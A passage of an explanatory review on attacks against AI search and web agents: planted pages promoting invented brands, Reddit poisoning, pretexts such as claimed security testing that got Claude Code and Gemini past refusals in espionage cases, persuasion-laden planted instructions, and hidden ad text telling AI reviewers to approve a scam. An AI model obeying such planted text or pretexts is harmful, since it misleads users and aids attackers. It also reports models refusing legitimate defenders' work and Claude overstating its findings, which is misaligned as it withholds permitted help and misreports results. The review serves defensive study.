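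Developers have since released newer models than the 13 in SearchGEO. In September 2026, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agents searched a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones, and chose which pages to open. The planted pages promoted invented brands in three ways: with a bare assertion, within an ordinary-looking guide or review, or with apparent support from ratings, certificates and user feedback. These are the shares of runs that ended in endorsement, counting only runs in which the agent saw a planted page about the brand:

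| Model | Prompt | Bare assertion | Ordinary-looking guide | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With warning | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | With warning | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | With warning | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

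The newer models were still vulnerable, although these rates aren't directly comparable with SearchGEO's because the questions and pages were different. The warning helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 a lot and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. Across the ten models, it also increased token use (the amount of text they processed) by an average of 24.5% and made their answers slightly less useful.

With the warning, agents found independent evidence about the invented brand in about 17% of runs, compared with 2% without it. Bi and colleagues conclude that such checking rarely leads an agent to change its mind. Their figures suggest instead that agents rarely find such evidence after accepting the brand, but usually change their minds when they do. The agent visibly accepted the brand first and then found independent evidence in only 23 of the 3,600 runs with the warning, and it dropped the brand from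 its final recommendation in 17 of those 23.

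## The BBC reporter's invented ranking and other tests on live services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled the search results. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a false page on the open web and waited for commercial services to find it.

### One article about hot dogs

Germain described the test in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that people were changing what AI tools say just by publishing articles on their own websites. To check, he wrote an article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and posted it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He put himself first, ahead of some real reporters who had given permission and some invented ones. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become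 the World’s Best Anything* adds that he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Google's Gemini copied the reporter's text almost word for word, both in its own app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

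Germain also published a ranking of traffic police by their hula-hooping, full of officers he had made up. He had already told Google about the problem when his interviewer searched for the ranking during their conversation, and the AI Overview described two of the officers as real.

### Why one page was enough

Almost nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, and according to Gizmodo, Google's data on searches for it is a flat line. An agent that looks for the best hot-dog eater in that group finds one page that answers the question. It can either repeat that answer or respond that it has no reliable information. The question also implies that such a ranking exists, which makes the second response less likely.

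The test therefore shows what happens when evidence is missing, but very little about the effect of authoritative language. A page that calls a vacuum cleaner the industry standard competes with pages from rival manufacturers, reviewers and testing sites. Germain's page had no competitors, and he had no plainer version to compare it with. He also invented evidence (an event and a score), so his success can't be attributed to tone.

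Someone who visited Germain's site would at least see that he had ranked himself first. He argues that people who get the same claim from an AI rarely check the source. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, he said about 60% of Google searches end without a click. Some of those searches, such as weather checks, presumably didn't require visiting a site.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the AI still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now carried his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it while explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can reinforce it, much as the planted pages in a false consensus reinforce one another. But the search engine may not have picked up her page yet.

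By the time Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview had changed to say that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical list of famous reporters. When asked for real information, it named Germain but dismissed the claim as coming from one misleading or humorous source, and linked to his article.

Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had caught on. They may have, but the search results had also changed and now included news coverage of the hoax. The AI Overview mentioned a "recent study" in which fabricated blog posts had fooled AI systems on this question. Correcting one famous example this way wouldn't protect answers to other obscure questions.

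False answers to obscure questions can cause harm. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. As with the hot dog question, there are probably few other pages about one little-known man to contradict a false one.

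### A sentence added to a popular page

Many web pages usually address the same question about a product or service. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, first posted May 2026 and later revised) tests whether a single sentence on one of those pages can still get an invented product into an agent's report.

The researchers tested three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all running on GPT-4o-mini, with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch in Detroit. The agents searched the live web through Google. Only when the results included a page the researchers had chosen did their software add about 13 words promoting an invented product, before the agent saw the result. The researchers posted nothing false on the real web, but they still measured how often a chosen page reaches the agent.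 Researchers in most of the earlier experiments assumed that it would.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from eight platforms where users write the content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The agents retrieved the same pages repeatedly, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum. Some repetition is expected, because the 176 questions are 16 original questions and ten rephrasings of each.

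These are the results when the researchers altered one page per topic:

| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the product, if it did | Report named the product, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Reports named the product only when the altered page had reached the agent, so the last column is the other two multiplied together. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% of generated reports, but those figures come from the middle column, which covers only the cases where the page reached the agent. Across all questions, the attack got the product into 22–37% of reports.

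Naming a product is also a weaker result than endorsing it. In one example, an invented restaurant near Austin appears after several real ones, while in another, an invented dating app comes first. The agents included these names even though the added words made up at most about 3% of what they retrieved. Competing pages didn't keep the false claim out of the answers, but they often kept it from being the whole answer, as it was in Germain's test.

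The attack's success varied widely by topic. When the altered page reached the agents, they named an invented roadside assistance company in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues guess that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the agents rarely returned to the same user-written page, so the attack had no good target.

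In the main test, the agents saw only a search snippet of about 25 words, and the researchers put their sentence straight into it. This favours the attacker, because a real commenter can't choose which part of a long discussion Google quotes. A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added to the end of up to three threads per topic. When an altered thread reached the agents, they named the product in 30–53% of reports, so the effect doesn't depend on the snippet.

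The study didn't test whether moderators would delete such comments before an agent read them, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing falsehoods, so they only counted what those agents cited. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI's version. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed to this kind of attack, but an agent can also read pages it doesn't cite.

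In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says the results occurred because models often treat a text's similarity to the question as a sign of accuracy. This fits the finding by Wan and colleagues that a line declaring a page relevant had more effect than added references. Zhang told 404 Media that models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as a government website. That is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which a physician's hint had far more influence than a student's. Perhaps models give more weight to a source's rank when the text states it than when the only clue is a web address. The study tested neither explanation.

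The obvious defence is to ignore user-written pages. When the researchers blocked all eight platforms for Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude, plausibly but without support from their numbers, that blocking makes reports worse. They argue that the score, which another model assigns, mostly reflects how well a report is written and may miss the loss of first-hand experience.

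Screening for strange wording also failed, because the added text was more fluent than real comments. A filter that removed unusual language would have removed the real comments first.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Companies were using Germain's method before he tried it. He recalls a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, cited a list where a company had ranked itself first about 44% of the time. His other examples include an AI answer that described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects, and recommendations of hair transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts that came straight from press releases.

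However, a citation doesn't guarantee a recommendation. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes Ray's check of 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a page where a brand ranked itself first, they left that brand out of the recommendation 83% of the time. A company that publishes such a list may therefore help its competitors.

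The 83% figure has no baseline, though, so a brand that appears in 17% of these answers might have appeared in none without its list. Ray's work includes helping companies that Google has penalised, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject. It is also unclear how much of the contrast with Germain's test comes from the many competing pages about software and how much from changes Google made between February and October.

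Some companies try to influence chatbots through Reddit instead of their own sites. In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and longevity, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators blamed companies that were posting there to influence chatbots. One moderator later described a thread that looked like an ordinary question about cholesterol until its author added a link to an app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots to comment on it.

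After hearing of such cases, Zhang and colleagues tested Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, adapted from Reddit posts. In 10% of cases, the agent's report named a compound that doesn't exist. The altered text reached the agent only 21.5% of the time, much less often than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied. When the text did reach the agent, it named the compound almost half the time.

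Reddit is an attractive target partly because AI companies pay for its content. Columbia Journalism Review puts Google's licence at $60 million a year and OpenAI's at an estimated $70 million, and links these deals to how often Reddit now appears when people search.

### New spam rules and the difficulty of enforcing them

Google and OpenAI both told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On May 15, 2026, Google changed its definition of spam. According to Search Engine Land, which printed both versions, the old one covered only attempts to rank highly in search results, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's policy penalizes spam with a lower ranking or removal from the results.

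*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google described the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) also found no new rules in it. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to help website owners appear in its AI answers. Google thus encourages optimisation but forbids manipulation, and the difference depends largely on whether an author meant to inform or deceive, which a single "best of" list doesn't show.

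In October, Google also began telling publishers that it was "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, reports that Google extended its advice on spam from users that month to cover tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps. Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, expects the new advice to affect which sites Google's staff penalise.

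Ray counts four spam updates in 2026 and predicts a larger one soon. When asked about self-promoting lists and similar tactics, Google's John Mueller said that Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

Lowering a site's ranking can work against a company's blog, but it works poorly against a single Reddit comment, because Google would have to demote pages that thousands of honest people wrote. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell study to make the same point. Moderators can remove individual comments, but Zhang points out that they can't ban people from recommending a restaurant, and a planted recommendation looks just like a real one. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content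 and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them.

Courts may put more pressure on search companies than spam does. A US law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but Germain suggests that it may not protect a company whose own AI writes the answer. According to 404 Media, a German court has already ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show.

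## Malicious requests presented as security testing or research

A hospital might hire a security firm to try to break into its network, so that the hospital can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. The firm's tester asks an AI agent which of the hospital's servers run outdated software. A criminal who wants to hold the hospital to ransom could ask the same question in the same words. Only the tester has the hospital's permission, but the agent can't verify that, even from a pasted contract, because the criminal could forge one. Teachers who explain how fraud works and novelists who write about poisoners also can't prove their purpose just by typing it.

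A safety check therefore has to decide how much weight to give a claimed purpose. Imagine that 10,000 people ask for this kind of help, of whom 100 are attackers, and that attackers claim to have permission more often because they expect to need an excuse. These numbers are invented:

| | Claim permission | Don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Attackers | 80 | 20 |

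A policy of helping only people who claim permission would help 80 attackers and refuse 7,920 honest users. Once attackers learned the rule, all 100 attackers would make the claim. A policy of treating the claim as a warning sign would stop 80 attackers but also refuse 1,980 honest users. This second policy has some logic, because the claim raises the probability that someone is an attacker from 1% to about 4%, but 96% of the people it refuses are honest.

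Franklin and colleagues use the term "critic evasion" for deliberately presenting malicious requests as security testing or research. They cite jailbreaking studies by Shen and colleagues (2024), Weinberg (2025) and Kirch and colleagues (2025) as support.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by what it would do and ignoring its claimed purpose. In one of its examples, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions after a different opening remark. The refusal was reasonable, since that request apparently opened with an openly malicious remark. The problem is that the models complied with the other request, because experts judged that the actions would carry out core steps of stealing login details and that legitimate users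 would rarely ask for them.

In one framework, experts rate a request on how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it involves, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A developer then decides which ratings to allow. The strictest example policy permits only requests with a low risk of harm and at least a moderate benefit to defenders.

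This removes the incentive to lie, but it means refusing genuine testers who need to do something risky along with criminals. Linder and colleagues relied on manual ratings and did not measure how many attackers or defenders each policy would turn away. They also acknowledge that an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, and cite a 2025 espionage campaign as an example.

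### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the agent helped steal data and sort it by intelligence value.

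Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using Claude for defensive testing. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says the operators told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm.

The people using the agent supplied this pretext. The campaign is therefore evidence that a claimed purpose can get past a model's trained refusals, but not that it can do so when it comes from a web page the agent reads.

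It is also unclear how much the pretext contributed, because the operators split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, without revealing the overall aim. Anthropic's full report describes the role-play as the key, while the summary mentions the splitting first. Neither compares the same tasks with and without the pretext, and Claude might have done some of them without it.

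A later analysis makes this more plausible. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because its software chained the tasks together with little human involvement, and a safety check that examines one request at a time can't detect that software.

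Anthropic says it eventually detected the operators because of their sustained activity. At its peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary originally said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day.) Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. These measures look for patterns of behaviour, which are harder to pass off as legitimate than a single request.

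The campaign's methods have since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works similarly.

### What outside experts questioned

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign. Outside experts mostly doubted that the attack had been so autonomous. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, thought it looked more like advanced automation under human direction, and that existing software could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science and AI, found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes,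 who teaches at Columbia and NYU, considered the attacks trivial and was more worried that an AI had largely coordinated them.

Anthropic's own account partly supports the sceptics. Claude often overstated its findings. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) adds that few of the attacks succeeded, that the attackers used tools defenders already know how to detect, and that Anthropic didn't publish the specific techniques. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, asked why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got "stonewalling". He seems to have misread the figure, which is the share of the work that AI did, not the share of requests that Claude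 accepted. Tests with real defenders do support his complaint about stonewalling.

None of these critics disputed the pretext, and Mitrokotsa thought the attackers got past Claude's restrictions mainly by splitting the work into small pieces and presenting them as legitimate testing. But only Anthropic has the conversations, so nobody outside the company can check how Claude responded to the claim.

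### Similar pretexts used on Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked attacker who asked Google's Gemini about weaknesses in a system they had already compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. When the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. Google says the attacker then used this pretext for several weeks.

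This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in Anthropic's report, because the same attacker got different responses with and without the claim. But it is a single case, and other parts of the request may also have changed. Google also notes that the questions would have been benign if a real competitor had asked them.

An Iranian state-sponsored group using Gemini pretended to be students or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. It asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its operations. The content of a request can therefore expose an attacker even when the claimed purpose sounds plausible.

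Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind both campaigns, and strengthened its classifiers and the model. In May 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were still inventing security-research scenarios. It also found that some attackers register accounts automatically and switch between them, so a ban disrupts them much less.

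### Refusals of real defenders

Making models more suspicious of claimed purposes harms people whose claims are true. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured this harm with 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

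The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that avoided useful detail as well as outright refusals, and software classified the answers by looking for typical phrases. Refusals were most common in some of the work that matters most during an attack:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
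| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

Requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The words alone may not account for the difference. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the numbers are consistent with a comparison against all the other requests in the set, many of which were probably about safer tasks.

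Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often make such claims. If the second explanation is right, the model is following the policy from the invented example, where treating the claim as a warning sign mostly harms honest users.

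This result is less certain than it appears. The published percentages imply that only about 6% of the requests stated authorisation, and people may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something risky. To test this, the researchers removed the statement from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they resubmitted only requests that a model had already refused, the rate could only fall, and some of the drop may be chance. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a statement of authorisation and attack-related words seems to be based on about ten requests.

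The researchers also tried to predict refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a predictor that used only the presence of attack-related words or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were evidently responding to how closely a request's overall meaning resembled that of harmful requests, not just to a few words. Network defenders will find this resemblance hard to avoid, because stopping an attack involves explaining how it works.

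Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for autonomous agents. After a refusal, a student can rephrase the question, but an agent may leave a system exposed and report the job as finished. Developers often write in a security agent's instructions that it is authorised to analyse threats, and this statement might make refusals more likely. The study didn't test agents, so both points are predictions.

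More recent evidence is mostly individual complaints. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, and then its cyber safeguards stopped the work. He finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows security research on one's own systems, so the safeguards blocked permitted work. Cornelißen notes that this is one person's experience and that the developer didn't name the Claude model.

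Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, writes in *The safety penalty* that restrictions like these also slow down security teams responding to an attack in progress. Bianco argues that organisations need defensive AI they control themselves.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to reproduce it (InternetUA, *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки*, 2026). A suspected vulnerability may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. If a model finds bugs but refuses to test them, the tester has a list of possible problems and no good way to decide which to fix first.

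### Checking identity instead of believing a claim

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer security professionals a way to prove their identity outside the conversation. Anyone can write in a prompt that they work for a security firm, but obtaining a false identity document or setting up a convincing company takes more effort.

OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added more levels of access for people who provide more proof that they are defenders. For individuals, the process includes a government ID check. Since September, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

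The programme is now part of a product range called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, while Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Approved users who turn the option on get fewer refusals on supported models, but some safeguards still apply.

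Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and Anthropic reviews organisations for Specialized Access with the US government. The company retains data by default to look for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, it had already given its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says this early access gave those organisations time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models.

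The two companies don't apply identity checks to every request. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, and uses the verification programme for riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. This division is sensible because knowing who someone is helps most when the request could be either legitimate or malicious.

However, verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their purpose. OpenAI requires users to test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but it still relies largely on the tester's word that a particular hospital has agreed. The main difference verification makes is that a user who lies can lose access and is easier to trace.

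In one of Anthropic's own cases, an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Such a person might have a genuine record as a security researcher. In the same group of cases, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had belonged to a verified customer, the attacker could have inherited that customer's access. That risk may be one reason Anthropic is requiring members of its Defense tier to give up such keys by December 15, 2026.

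Governments are even harder to screen for, because they can pressure real companies or set up fake ones. Anthropic says it considers the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. As a result, it will inevitably turn away some honest defenders.

Verification can also come too late for a company that discovers an intrusion before it has applied, since Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. InternetUA also reports complaints that even verified users can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

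Some security teams have switched to running open models on their own computers, partly because of refusals and partly to keep undisclosed vulnerabilities private. Attackers can do the same, so Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more. GTG-1002 nevertheless chose to deceive Claude, which suggests that it considered a restricted model more useful than the open ones available in 2025.

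Finally, these programmes verify the account holder, not whoever wrote the pages an agent reads. A verified tester's agent might open a malicious page while investigating an attack. Because the developer has reduced the agent's refusals for this kind of work, it could be less likely than an ordinary user's agent to reject a harmful request on that page. None of the studies above tested this.

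## Web pages that use persuasion or claimed approval to back an instruction

The spies who deceived Claude and Gemini made their claims directly to the model. Someone who writes a web page can make similar claims to an agent working for someone else. The writer might tell the agent to do something and add that the site requires it, that other users have already done it, that a reviewer has approved it, or that it is part of a test. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

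### Persuasion on copies of six websites

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, ran six models as agents on working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as looking up the details of a calendar event. In a field that site users can edit, the researchers placed a paragraph telling the agent to click a button or link. One version posed as an administrator's notice that the agent had to accept terms before continuing.

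Each paragraph combined one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of human persuasion with one of five techniques known to work on language models. With 18 tasks, that made 630 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked, which took it to a pornographic site. The researchers didn't measure what the agent did next, but they argue that the click is the critical step, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads afterwards.

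The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Korgul and colleagues suggest that models that are better at staying on task are also harder to divert. GPT-5 and Claude fit this pattern, but LLaMA 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate despite completing only 22% of its ordinary tasks. It may have avoided some attacks because it was bad at using websites. In another 639 runs, agents read the planted text and then used up all 35 allowed steps, so an attack could waste a user's time even when the agent didn't click.

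The paper reports each persuasion principle's share of the successful attacks rather than its success rate, but the rates can be calculated from the counts because each principle appeared in 540 runs. Agents clicked in about 32% of runs that used social proof or consistency (an appeal to act in line with an earlier commitment), 24–25% of those that used reciprocity, authority or scarcity, 21% of those that used liking, and 18% of those that used unity (an appeal to a shared identity). Social proof also worked best in Filandrianos and colleagues' test of product descriptions, where authority had no consistent effect.

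Success rates varied slightly more among the five techniques aimed at models. Telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions worked in 15% of runs, while giving it a ready-made series of reasoning steps worked in 30%.

Every paragraph used some form of persuasion, so the experiment can't show how many agents would have obeyed a bare instruction. It compares kinds of persuasion, and the differences between them are modest.

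### Buttons, placement and wording that fits the task

Whether the page presented the instruction as a button or a link made a bigger difference. In a paired test on the Gmail copy, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 66% of button attacks and 9% of link attacks. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each fell for 46% with a button and 6% with a link. Perhaps a button looks like part of the site, while a link looks like something another user posted.

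The instruction's placement also affected how often agents followed it. On the LinkedIn copy, agents had to find out whether a job candidate could legally work in the EU. Three open-weight models followed the instruction in 52% of cases when it was in the "About" section of the candidate's profile, but in only 4% when it was in an unrelated post. When the user told the agent to look in the "About" section, the rate rose to 59%. An attacker who can guess where an agent will look therefore has a large advantage.

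The researchers also changed up to a fifth of the wording to refer to the user's task, for example by mentioning the event's details instead of "content". This raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 39 out of 210 on one calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on one food-delivery task. Not every model became more vulnerable, and the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly on the delivery task.

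These multiples start from a low base, since the generic wording succeeded in only 3.3% and 6.7% of runs on the two tasks. Both rates are far below the overall average of 25%, although the paper describes these tasks as the most vulnerable. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. The result is still plausible, because an agent has less reason to question an instruction that seems to be a step in the user's own task.

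Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that an attacker could develop attacks on the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones. But 77 of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 used a button, so the button rather than the argument may explain why they also worked on other models.

### False confirmation in security exercises

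An attacker can also plant misleading evidence that contains no instruction, as with the fake reviews that fooled search agents. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, tested this on security agents, which often have to read material that an attacker may have written. They built 11 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent had to find a weakness in a small web application and use it to recover a secret string, the flag. They then added one of 14 traps to the application's pages without changing the weakness or the solution. The traps belonged to five families:

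- **Goal hijack:** an official-looking hint sends the agent after a false objective, usually a fake administrator's page.
- **Exploration bait:** the page mentions a tempting file or address that has nothing to do with the solution.
- **False validation:** a message or badge makes a wrong result look confirmed.
- **False authority:** a hint appears more official than it is.
- **Time sink:** the page suggests extra work that leads nowhere.

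The traps' most consistent effect was to make agents work longer. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Successful runs without a trap took about 10 to 30 turns, so a trap could easily double the number of turns. These figures probably understate the extra work because they leave out failed runs.

The effect on success varied by model. Goal hijack and exploration bait eliminated roughly half to two-thirds of GPT-OSS 120B's successes. Gemma-4 31B lost almost none, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash was in between. GPT-5 also lost some, but to save money the researchers tested it on only the five traps that had harmed the other models most.

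False validation, the family closest to a claim of approval, did moderate damage overall, but one fake confirmation page did much more. DeepSeek solved one challenge in all five attempts without the page and in two of five with it. Gemma still solved another challenge every time, but needed 39 more turns than its usual 10 or so. The agents could submit any flag to a trusted checking service, which probably limited the harm. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 never adopted a false colour code when it had a tool for checking it.

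The experiment included only one false authority trap, a short hint pointing to a setup page, and it barely affected success. The goal hijack traps also used official-looking cues and were among the most harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that agents ignore authority.

Following a decoy didn't always lead to failure:

| Model | Runs in which it followed a decoy | Solved after following one | Solved otherwise |
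|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about four for the others. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding a decoy than on giving up on it quickly. Part of the gap between the last two columns may instead reflect harder challenges, since an agent that is already stuck has more reason to try a decoy. The researchers also didn't test harmless added text, and they ran only five trials for each combination of model, challenge and trap.

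### An advertisement that said it was already approved

The real page that comes closest to critic evasion was written to deceive a safety check. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text in its code, aimed at AI systems that review advertisements, claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and told the reviewer to approve it. The attackers made 24 such attempts on the page, hidden from people and security filters in different ways.

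Chrome's critic avoids this kind of attack because it sees no web content, but an AI system can't review an advertisement without reading it. The system could still ignore any approval claimed in the advertisement, since a real compliance team would record its decision somewhere the advertiser can't edit.

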